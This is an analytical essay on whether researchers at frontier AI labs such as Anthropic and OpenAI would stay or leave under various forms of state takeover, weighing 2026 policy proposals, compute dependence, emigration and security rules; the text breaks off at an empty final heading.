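# Would researchers stay if the state took over a frontier AI lab?

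## What a state takeover of an AI lab could mean for its staff

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains some of the most capable AI models. No government owns any of these companies. As their models become useful for cyber operations, intelligence and military planning, politicians, especially in the United States, have begun to ask whether that should change.

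A state takeover is any arrangement that gives a government the final say over a lab's work, with or without ownership. Nationalization is a takeover in which the government becomes the owner of the company or its assets. In soft nationalization, the lab stays privately owned while the government gradually gains control through contracts, orders, security rules or board seats. A government could take over a lab without keeping its researchers, and much of the takeover's value may depend on whether they stay.

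### Proposals for public ownership in 2026

The most far-reaching bill comes from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. Introduced on 18 June 2026, it would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold at $200 million a year in AI-related receipts and imposes the tax 90 days after enactment. A seven-member commission would hold the stock for the public and vote the shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and it has not. It lapses when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Sanders will then be in the Senate majority, but Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) describes him campaigning for a pause on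 advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, rather than for the stock tax.

President Donald Trump has discussed government stakes in AI companies, a smaller step than a takeover. In early June 2026, he told reporters of a plan to meet AI executives about such stakes. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered 5 percent of itself, worth about $42.6 billion (Techdirt, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*, 2026). In a TIME interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs and said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic and the administration both deny having discussed a stake in that company. As far as the public record shows, Trump's position is unchanged as of December 2026.

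A draft bill by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" around superintelligence. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026), in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published the draft on 18 March with a long summary that does not mention nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the clause as a sign of contingency planning, not as a policy plan. That seems right, because the same words appeared in an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Biometric Update reported that in that bill they are part of an instruction to the Energy Department to draw up options in case its tests suggest that superintelligence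 is likely to arise. Drawing up options would not change who employs a lab's staff. Congress has enacted neither bill.

Outside Congress, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued for outright government ownership in the Guardian on 23 August. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the government take over the two companies and run them as public agencies if investors abandon them. Investors have not abandoned them so far.

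Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Cairo Review instead describes formal nationalization as a crisis option and says soft nationalization is already under way. The events of 2026 fit the Cairo Review's view better. Every proposal for state ownership is stalled, conditional or vague, whereas officials have already intervened in the release of a model.

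### What a government can seize

A lab runs on compute, model weights, code, data and people. Compute means the specialized chips and data centers needed to train and run AI models. This hardware is hard to hide, but cloud companies own much of it, so a government that took over a lab would still have to deal with them. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run a copy of it. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes them as billions of dollars of research in a file that fits on a thumb drive. It also objects that Blackburn's draft would make developers hand over weights, code and training data to the Energy Department on request, before they could deploy a model. A state can evidently try to get those assets without buying anything.

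People are different. A new owner takes over the company's side of their employment contracts, and an ordinary contract leaves them free to resign.

How much it matters whether researchers stay depends on what the government wants. If it wants only today's model, it needs only the weights and enough compute. But Schneier and Sanders point out that frontier models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. To stay at the frontier, the government would have to keep training new models, and it would need people who know how.

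Some of what a lab's staff know is in the code and internal documents. The rest is tacit knowledge, which they use in their work but have not written down and may not be able to. For example, a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks to train one model. Engineers watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data and should drift downward. Sometimes it jumps. The cause might be a bad stretch of data, a faulty chip or a setting that makes the model learn too fast, or the jump might be harmless and the loss will recover by itself. While the expensive hardware keeps running, someone has to decide whether to wait or to go back to a saved copy and skip some data. An experienced engineer often decides by the look of the curve and the memory of other runs that went wrong. The log afterwards records that the team went back to the saved copy, but probably not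 why this jump looked worse than earlier ones.

Governments face the same difficulty even when they have far more power over companies than Washington does. An essay in the Cairo Review notes that Beijing could compel its labs to cooperate much more easily, yet Chinese policy documents emphasize attracting talent and reforming pay. The essay argues that a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

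### Five forms of takeover

**Directed contracts and security rules** are the mildest form of takeover, at least formally. The government becomes a customer the lab depends on, or the authority whose approval it needs, and uses that position to direct the lab's work. The Cairo Review predicts that control will escalate from reporting and model tests to government permission for some releases, and then to classified development in secure facilities. Staff keep their employer, salary and shares, although the shares are worth less if the government blocks a profitable product.

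After a takeover, some staff would need security clearances, which the US government generally grants only to citizens, so foreign team members could lose access to some projects. Cleared staff could not publish classified results or discuss them with colleagues outside the project. The government may also want uses that staff oppose, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Finished work may also go unused. In mid-2026, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a model the company considered ready for release.

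**An equity stake** sounds more drastic, and for staff it may be less so. A holding of 5 percent does not give a government the final say over anything, so by itself it is not a takeover. Employer, secrecy rules, research agenda and publication policy can all stay as they were. Staff would mainly notice it in their shares. The $42.6 billion figure for OpenAI's offer assumes that the whole company is worth $852 billion. An employee with a thousandth of one percent of it holds about $8.5 million. If the company created new shares to give the government 5 percent, that holding would shrink to about $8.1 million. Under Sanders's 50 percent it would shrink to about $4.3 million. Both sums assume that the company's total value stays put, which is doubtful, since investors might mark it down for fear of political interference or up in the hope of state support. (Sanders's bill forbids the fund to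 pay for bailouts.)

**Government board seats** give the state control in return for its money. Directors appoint the chief executive and approve budgets and large projects, so government directors with enough votes could close a research program or hold back a model. Staff contracts would not change immediately. Pay, shares and publication policy would stay under company rules, which the board can rewrite. The board can make the company more secretive, but only the government itself can classify research as a state secret.

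Sanders's bill comes closest to this form, but it uses shareholder votes instead of reserved seats. The commission would use its votes to block decisions it thought harmful to the public, which Sanders told reporters could include those leading to widespread job loss, according to Roll Call. With exactly half of the votes, it could block most proposals but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass any. One of the seven commissioners would represent expertise in AI safety. Working under such a body might appeal more to a researcher who thinks the labs move too fast than to one who joined to ship products quickly.

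**Full ownership** changes the employer. The lab becomes an agency or a state-owned company, and a state-owned company can keep its own pay scale more easily. Schneier and Sanders choose the agency. They would split each lab in two, with research and product development in something like a national laboratory and the data centers in something like a public utility. Pay would follow the civil service, and employees who found that too little "can go elsewhere". Employees would also give up what the article calls hypothetical billions in equity. Fair compensation could reduce that loss for shares already earned, but an agency has no stock to grant in later years.

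Under the same plan, public labs would be open and transparent, so staff might publish more than they do now, although a state takeover is usually expected to bring more secrecy. Schneier and Sanders would also narrow the permitted work by dropping the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, in favor of making AI useful to society. Researchers who joined a lab to build AGI would lose the job they came for, whatever they were paid.

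**A merger of several labs into one state project** is the most extensive form of takeover. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a US National Project, in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, advise against it. Former competitors would become colleagues under a new employer, with new managers and a single research agenda, and some teams would duplicate each other's work. A project meant to keep its methods from rival states and terrorists would presumably allow little publication. Pay and any compensation for shares would depend on the law that created the project. The paper's summary lists seven challenges for such a project, from keeping a lead over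 other countries to preventing a power grab, but does not include keeping the staff.

A merger also differs from the other forms of takeover in how it affects a researcher's outside option, the best job or other course open to someone who leaves. Researchers can still move to another lab if the government takes over only one, but not if it takes over all of them. The government might be able to close off those jobs without buying the other labs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that it could use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law that lets the president direct companies to put national defense orders first, to claim so much compute that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. How far the DPA reaches is contested. If this worked, unhappy researchers would have fewer places to go, even though they would have more reason to leave.

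### Four kinds of loss

"Losing researchers" covers several different events, and they do not cost a government the same.

Some people quit the field. They retire on the money from shares they have already sold, or move into teaching or another science. The lab loses their knowledge without a competitor gaining it.

Others join or found a rival lab, which gains the skills and tacit knowledge that the state-run lab loses. If the rival is in the same country, the country may lose little overall, though the state project still falls behind a private company that the government does not control. This is probably the easiest move for a researcher, as long as there are private labs with enough compute.

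Researchers moving abroad should worry a government most, because they would take their knowledge to a lab under another state's authority. Such a move is also harder for the researcher, who has to relocate a household and may have to deal with export and secrecy laws. It is easier for foreign researchers who would be going home, and they are also the people clearance rules are most likely to exclude.

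The remaining kind of loss comes from people who stay for the salary, or because they have nowhere better to go, but work less hard. They stop volunteering ideas, keep to office hours, and leave odd-looking loss curves for someone else to investigate. Attrition, the share of staff who leave in a given period, does not measure this. A government that prevented staff from leaving might therefore see very low attrition even as the lab's progress slowed.

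Attrition is a misleading measure for two more reasons. Staff leave labs every year without any takeover, so only departures beyond the usual number can be attributed to one. Attrition also counts all staff equally, while progress may depend heavily on key researchers, the small group whose loss would noticeably slow a lab. Losing twenty particular people could make a lab miss a generation of models, even if it could lose a tenth of its employees with little effect.

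## The case that a takeover would drive out key researchers

One view is that a state takeover would defeat its own purpose, because the government would gain the company but lose the few people who made it worth taking. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, makes this case most fully in the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* It followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, when officials threatened to use the DPA to change the company's terms of service and then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. jhallard sets the legal questions aside, assuming that a government with enough at stake can change the law, and asks what would be left of the lab after a takeover.

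### Why a lab is not a steel mill

Presidents have mostly used the DPA to steer heavy industry, from steel and ships in the Korean War to medical supplies during COVID. A frontier lab resembles heavy industry in some ways. It needs land, gas turbines and data centers, and it turns large amounts of raw material (data) into a product other businesses depend on.

According to jhallard, AI labs, unlike steelmakers, don't know the recipe for their product. Their staff choose the settings for a training run partly by guesswork and bet that trends from small runs will hold in a large one. Sometimes an experiment works superbly and nobody can explain why. A government that seized the lab's files would get only the results of earlier guesses.

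Speed also matters, because the top model on performance rankings can change within weeks. jhallard put the US lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026. Much military work doesn't need the newest model because reliability matters more, but in cyber operations a small advantage may decide the outcome.

Three feedback loops, which jhallard calls flywheels, keep a leading lab in front. Users choose the best model, and their use of it provides data for training the next one. Revenue increases the company's value, which helps it raise money for compute and staff. The lab's programmers also use its coding model to build the next one, so a better model speeds up development. The essay's scenario describes what happens when these loops run backward.

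### The scenario, step by step

In this invented scenario, which uses Anthropic as the example, the government at first gets everything it demands. The Pentagon uses its legal powers to get an existing model on its own terms. Within a quarter that model is out of date, so officials ask for the newest one. They get it, but find that it refuses some requests, such as sorting what look like intercepted American emails. The refusals are in the model weights, so there is no outside filter to switch off. Officials demand a version without the refusals, and after a legal fight the company has to make one.

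Then employees put in less effort. They work late less often, send more formal messages, and write memos to protect themselves from blame where they used to just fix things. They deliver the modified model, but it takes twice as long as such a job normally would. The government doesn't notice the slowdown, and most employees are barely aware of it.

Soon, three or four important people leave in the same month. The first are probably senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, because the forced change undid their work and they can afford to give up their shares. The damage comes from the reorganization that follows. New people take over fragile systems that their predecessors understood, and managers spend their time on the handover instead of the next model. The delay spreads from the government project to other research teams.

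Next, investors start to worry that the state might requisition a lab's technology, and the lab's valuation falls even before the government has seized any chips. At the time of writing, jhallard described the labs as valued at about 25 times their revenue, far from profitable, and committed to compute purchases worth billions or tens of billions of dollars each. They had signed those contracts expecting to raise more money easily. As new money becomes harder to raise, the contracts start to look unaffordable.

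The government can't let the lab fail, because some of the largest US technology companies have too much invested in it. So the government guarantees the lab's loans and compute contracts and takes board seats in return. It also adds reporting duties and classified work, and the clearance rules divide the staff into those who can do that work and those who can't.

By now the employees' shares have lost much of their value. People who came for the money look for jobs elsewhere, following those who came for the mission, and rivals readily hire them. Business customers worry about politics and slow releases and don't renew their contracts. Consumers leave too, and the lab loses the data their use provided. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind domestic competitors, foreign labs or open-source projects.

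A retention bonus might keep the researchers who came for money, but the first to leave would be people whom a bonus probably would not persuade.

### Five premises that can be tested separately

The scenario depends on five claims about researchers, and they are not equally well supported.

1. **A few people matter greatly.** In jhallard's view, a handful of researchers can make the difference between leading the field and being in the middle of it. The evidence offered is pay: a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th. That shows how much labs value such people, but not what a lab loses when they go. Two of the essay's other examples even point the opposite way. OpenAI lost the senior staff who founded Anthropic and later lost others to Meta's hiring drive, yet jhallard still counts it among the leaders. The premise may also weaken with time, as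 jhallard concedes, if labs automate more of their research.

2. **They are already rich.** Many core researchers are said to have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If so, the prospect of more shares would do little to keep them. The essay gives no count, and "a surprising fraction" could mean a tenth or a half.

3. **They care about purpose.** OpenAI attracted top researchers as a nonprofit, when it could offer them little financial gain, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. Lockwood, criticizing a proposal for publicly run AI, likewise ridicules the idea that finding talent is only a matter of money. But these founders may be unlike the people who joined later, and jhallard notes that newer recruits have different motives. A sense of purpose could also keep people in a state lab, if they thought the country's safety depended on it.

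4. **Rivals will hire them.** California doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there can change labs freely. This premise holds only as long as there are rivals outside the government's control.

5. **Nobody can order them to try hard.** A government-appointed board can replace the chief executive, but "you can't force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week". This is the most plausible of the five and the hardest to check, because the drop in effort is supposed to be invisible. An outsider could at best look for indirect signs, such as longer gaps between models or government projects that take longer than similar commercial ones.

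### How a lab could fall behind without losing anyone

Some opponents of a takeover expect it to damage a lab even if everyone stays. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try different ideas and competition shows which work. Under government ownership, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer applies this argument to minority stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as full nationalization.

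In an essay, jhallard gives a more specific account of the bureaucratic part. Officials can see benchmark scores, compliance checklists and audit reports, but they can't easily see how fast a team is learning or which lab will be ahead in six months. A lab that depends on their approval will therefore work on what they can measure. This could also drive people out, since a researcher who needs a committee's consent to pursue an odd idea has a reason to take it elsewhere.

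Thierer's argument is strongest against a takeover of the whole industry. If the state ran one lab and private companies ran the others, competition would continue, and the state lab's failures would be easy to see. In addition, jhallard expects commercial demand to keep rewarding real ability, which would limit how far the government's preferences could distort the field.

An article in the Cairo Review similarly warns that a Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind if the state seized it. Chinese labs depend on young engineers, open research communities, foreign software developers and fierce competition between cities such as Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. A lab that answered mainly to officials could also improve its models more slowly. The article therefore expects Beijing to steer its labs through compute, procurement and licensing, and to seize one only if those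 methods failed, which might happen in a military crisis over Taiwan or if an indispensable lab resisted guidance.

This is weak evidence that researchers would leave. The article also gives a simpler reason for Beijing not to seize its labs, which is that it can already get most of what it wants without owning them. Beijing's policies on pay and recruitment also don't show what Chinese researchers would do after a seizure.

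### What Anthropic has told investors about its staff

Anthropic has publicly linked government action to the loss of staff, though through a different mechanism from jhallard's. In its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale, the company warned that immigration policy could "inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees" and that its political positions could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (reported in Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*).

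jhallard's essay describes the same threat as a tool of government. Officials could speed up visas for cooperative labs and delay them for others. Rahman cites official data showing that Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. In this case the state would push people out, whereas in the scenario they resign in protest. Visa rules can also keep people in their jobs. The administration has proposed ending the 60 days that foreign workers can stay in the country after losing a job, which would make quitting on principle riskier for them.

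In a prospectus, companies list almost anything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning shows that Anthropic thinks such losses are possible, not that it expects them.

Two special shares control Anthropic but carry no claim on its profits. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) suggests that the government could seize just those two for far less than the value of the whole company, and briefly lists "engineers could flee" among the complications. Employees would keep their ordinary shares, although the market value of those shares might fall. The seizure would first harm employees' sense of purpose, which is also where jhallard's scenario begins. If the government could gain control for so little, losing staff could be the biggest drawback of the takeover.

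### How investors and customers have reacted so far

In jhallard's scenario, the mere threat of government involvement is enough to start depriving the lab of money. The government has gone further than threats with Anthropic. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and in June the government put export controls on Fable 5. By mid-June, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label in September and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The company told investors that the fight could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, whoever wins in court.

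Anthropic has kept its customers and investors. Fortune (2026) reported in March that its app became the most downloaded in both the Apple and Android stores in the days after the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI instead. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than three months earlier, and its funds on hand at $131 billion. Revenue had been growing faster before that, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competing models and complaints about Anthropic's own.

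Anthropic went public on 19 November and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Employees' shares have made them richer. The valuation is about 26 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, close to the multiple that jhallard expected political risk to lower.

The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt recruitment either. Semafor reports that most of the company's conflicts with the White House have improved its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire.

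All this counts against the claim that a threat alone would drive researchers out. It is much weaker evidence about a real takeover, because Anthropic earned that reputation by refusing the Pentagon's demands. In jhallard's scenario, staff start to leave after the company is forced to give in, and Anthropic has not been. Investors may also have expected trouble from the start. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune in June, said that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention.

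A serious loss of confidence could do more damage now than when jhallard wrote, because the labs depend more on future growth to pay for compute. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the money it has on hand. Anthropic was profitable by the time Mowshowitz wrote, unlike the labs jhallard described, but it still needs years of growth to pay for that compute.

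### One lab under pressure, or all of them

In the essay's "intentionally simplified" scenario, a single uncooperative company faces the government while its competitors remain free to hire its staff and take its customers. That resembles the situation in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors it could face enforcement that similar rivals might not.

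But rivals outside state control also give the government less reason to take over a lab, if it can buy what it wants from one of them. When jhallard turns from one lab to the whole industry, jhallard assumes that no frontier lab is willing to work on the government's terms, and writes that "the game collapses" if one is. The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI suggests that such a lab may exist, at least for some military work.

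Rival labs outside state control are also less useful to some departing researchers than the fourth premise implies. Someone who quits because of military work may not want to join the competitor that accepted the contract, an objection that someone who quits over falling share prices wouldn't have. The researchers expected to leave first could therefore have fewer acceptable employers than those expected to follow.

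In the one-lab story, healthy competitors hire the failing company's staff. But later in the essay, jhallard argues that coercing any one lab would scare investors away from the whole sector. Rivals would then have less money to hire researchers just as more of them were looking for work.

A takeover of every lab would leave no domestic rivals to hire researchers who quit. The flight of talent and capital is only one of several outcomes jhallard describes as possible for the industry. The government might instead favor a single champion, which would slow down without strong competitors, or the labs might compete to please officials. The US lead would shrink in both cases even if few researchers left. The government might also wait until automation has made the staff easier to replace.

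A chain of events this long is less likely than any one of its steps. If each of six steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 26 percent chance. But the government could lose its lead without every step happening. The US is only months ahead of China, so it might fall behind if the work took twice as long, even if nobody resigned.

The essay is a thought experiment with no data on departures. It doesn't say how many senior researchers leave a frontier lab in a normal month, so readers can't tell from it whether three or four departures would be unusual.

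## The case that most researchers would stay

The case for staying is that most researchers would have nowhere better to go, unlike those who quit in jhallard's scenario. A government that controlled the large data centers would control what frontier researchers need for their work, and they could not get it back by moving abroad. The job might also change less than the word "nationalization" suggests. On this view, a few researchers would resign publicly, and the rest would complain but stay.

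### Leaving the lab means leaving the chips

Unlike a mathematician, who can quit a state institute and keep doing mathematics, someone who trains frontier models needs a data center. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. No university or start-up could raise that much money alone.

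Top researchers may well care more about "proximity to interesting problems" than about another million dollars, as jhallard argues. But that also gives them a reason to stay if the state has the compute, because many of the interesting problems are wherever the compute is.

The government could bring this about without seizing any chips. Belfield describes a joint project of the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. Other customers have already bought the current generation of chips, so the project orders the next generation in advance and trains a pilot model on it. If the pilot goes well, the project builds a bigger cluster with the generation after that. The remaining private and national projects then join it, and for a fixed period chipmakers sell their best chips to the project first, or eventually only to the project. A lab that stayed outside would keep the chips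 it had but fall further behind with each generation it couldn't buy.

The plan is feasible because only one to three companies operate at many steps of the chip supply chain. Belfield also suggests that governments could let a company build up a large stock of chips only if it accepts oversight, and could refuse to supply "compute havens", countries that set themselves up as unregulated places to train models.

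Belfield has willing partners in mind. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, considers how a president might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get a similar result by order. The law lets the president impose defense contracts on companies, and it also mentions control over how materials, services and facilities are distributed in the market. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading would let a president reserve frontier compute for the project, but says it is contested whether the plan is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the law more narrowly, as a way to have government orders filled first. On that reading, the government would have to buy the chips it wanted to keep from others, which would be enormously expensive.

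As jhallard points out, redirecting chip orders takes months or years, although a government willing to take over a working data center could put it to new use in weeks. In the meantime, a rival lab might still have enough compute to train a competitive model and would welcome new staff. But a researcher who could see that the rival would soon run out of compute might not want the job.

The need for compute is a stronger reason to stay for some researchers than for others. People who design the largest training runs have no substitute for a frontier cluster. People who study how models behave can do a good deal with open models, which anyone can download. Schneier and Sanders say these are only a few months behind the leading labs' models and note that even the large ones run on private servers. Many alignment researchers, whom jhallard expects to leave first, could work that way.

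All of this depends on progress continuing to require huge clusters. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if bigger training runs stopped producing better models, or if researchers learned to train good models with far less compute or across scattered data centers.

### Moving abroad

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led foreign politicians to make offers to the company. City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* reports that the city's mayor wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praising the company's "steadfastness". AI News reports that the British government took a more modest approach, which involved expanding in a country where Anthropic already had about 200 employees, and perhaps a second stock listing in London. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht rejects the idea of moving the whole company, arguing that "you cannot outright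 poach a frontier lab tomorrow". Leicht writes that people who think otherwise treat a lab as a group of smart engineers who might be talked into preferring Paris to San Francisco.

To escape the US government's control, a lab would have to move its chips, money and intellectual property as well as its staff. The president could probably block everything but the staff without asking Congress. Export rules already cover advanced AI chips, and shipping a company's own chips abroad counts as an export even without a sale. The president could use emergency powers over foreign transactions to freeze the money, and those powers might also cover code and model weights. The lab also couldn't move hundreds or thousands of people at once without being noticed.

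The lab could abandon its assets and start again abroad. But the government could press chipmakers that rely on American equipment or software not to supply it, and most large banks would rather drop the lab as a customer than lose their business in the United States. The staff would have what they remembered and their own savings, which might be enough to found a respectable AI company, though probably not one that could soon catch up with the labs they had left.

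So a lab's researchers can emigrate a few at a time, but the lab itself realistically can't. There are several objections to the claim that a lab can't emigrate.

A president who let AI hardware go abroad could easily still block a lab from leaving. Washington has allowed some chip sales to China and large data centers in the Middle East, but when Nvidia sells a chip abroad, the profits and most of the jobs stay in the United States, whereas a departing lab would take its profits and jobs with it.

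A lab might also move its headquarters and keep renting American data centers. That would be much easier, but the government could still cut off the lab's compute, which is the power the lab was trying to escape.

Another objection was that export rules covered chips but not models, so a lab could take its weights abroad. This objection weakened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls. The department withdrew the order after 18 days. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls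 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), its letter said that the models no longer needed a license even for a "deemed export", which means giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States. Still, a lab planning to leave could hardly count on the government not to impose the restriction again.

The German broadcaster DW reports that the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. This counts against the view that compute keeps researchers from leaving. A foreign researcher who permanently lost access to the lab's best models would have much less reason to stay, however many chips the lab had.

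The remaining objection is that other countries may build labs worth moving to. After the June order, European politicians called for AI that Washington could not switch off. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral, so some of this migration has already happened, and the US government did not obstruct it. Fortune (2026) considers Mistral the EU's most credible contender and reports that it was in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but Anthropic raised about nineteen times that amount in a single round this year.

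Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to team up with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Belfield had already sketched what allies could contribute to a joint project if the United States shut them out of its own: the Dutch and East Asian parts of the chip supply chain, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Nobody has built such a project yet, but it could offer a departing researcher both compute and distance from Washington. Belfield calls it very much a second-best choice for the allies, though, partly because the East Asian ones depend on American military protection.

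Moving abroad would probably also get harder as more people did it. The US government can ignore a few researchers leaving for Paris each year, but it would see a few hundred leaving in one month as a national security problem.

### The same employer, with different rules

People who expect soft nationalization generally think the government would settle for control over a few things, such as military uses and access by foreign rivals. Buying companies worth trillions of dollars would add expense and lawsuits but little extra control over those things. If they are right, researchers would still work for the same company, with the same managers and pay.

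Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government AGI project in the 2024 essay *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, but wrote that researchers need not become employees of the military. Aschenbrenner compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin develops as lead contractor while several allied governments share the costs. Belfield would let the AI companies profit from the project, because the government would need their active help, not just their obedience.

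A gradual takeover would also give researchers no obvious moment to resign. If the government bought a lab outright, every employee would have to decide whether to accept a new employer. But if it added a contract one year and a security rule the next, employees would stay unless they decided to quit, which would often mean giving up unvested shares.

The weak point in this case is the effect security rules would have on researchers' daily lives. Belfield lists the measures needed to protect a model from a hostile state's spies. Even citizens might not qualify to work on it if they had close relatives in a rival country. Investigators would ask staff about their finances, drug use and sexual preferences. Staff might need permission to attend a conference abroad, and they would work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield, who sees real advantages in a joint project, expects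 such measures "to severely impact recruitment and retention" and to slow research. A government that thought a lab important enough to take over would presumably want to guard it, so the job might well become much worse even if the employer stayed the same.

### Researchers who might welcome it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on 28 February 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He was answering questions just after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, and said the thought was an old one. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* also quotes him as saying that such a project "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory" and calling for a close partnership instead.

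The remark shows that the head of a leading lab does not find the idea outrageous, but it is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would cooperate. According to Fortune (2026), Altman defended the rushed Pentagon deal as a way to calm a fight that had raised, among other dangers, the prospect of the government nationalizing a lab. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman denied that the government had threatened OpenAI into the deal. In the same session, OpenAI's Katherine Mulligan said that the company's contracts would not oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI: "We control which models we deploy". Altman also does not speak for the staff, and Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly dismissed the safeguards in the Pentagon deal as "window dressing".

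Researchers worried about safety have a reason to prefer a state project, at least on paper. Competing labs are afraid to slow down because a rival might not. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set one threshold for pausing and stick to it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a design in which a junior engineer could halt a training run immediately, with more senior approval needed the longer the pause lasted. Staff could take objections to a review panel through a representative who kept their names secret. That might attract an alignment researcher who had spent years losing arguments to a product team. But a real government might not build such a project, especially if it took over the labs to beat China.

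Schneier and Sanders make a similar appeal to employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They present public ownership as a way to return to the companies' founding purpose, "if they are serious about it".

Aschenbrenner went furthest, predicting that researchers would join the government project and see it as their duty. In Situational Awareness, officials grow frightened in 2026 or 2027, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, and the leading labs "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, and the project is under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. Life there is much as it was in San Francisco, with the same small circle working all day and gossiping about lab politics at the weekend.

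That window has only just opened as of December 2026, so the forecast has not failed. The commercial part has held up well. Aschenbrenner expected AI to bring big tech companies more than $100 billion a year by about now, and Anthropic alone is earning about $67 billion a year at its current rate. The political part looks less accurate so far. The government has become heavily involved, but through a contract dispute and an export order. The labs are competing as hard as ever, and one of them has been fighting the Pentagon in court.

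The forecast is weak evidence about what researchers would do. Aschenbrenner reports that most of his friends in San Francisco found a government project obvious once they considered the idea. Their agreement that it would happen doesn't show that they would join it. They also said this before any lab had clashed with the government in the way Anthropic has. And Aschenbrenner's list of security measures for the core team includes "reduced freedom to leave", which would hardly be needed if everyone felt the call of duty.

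### One lab taken, or all of them

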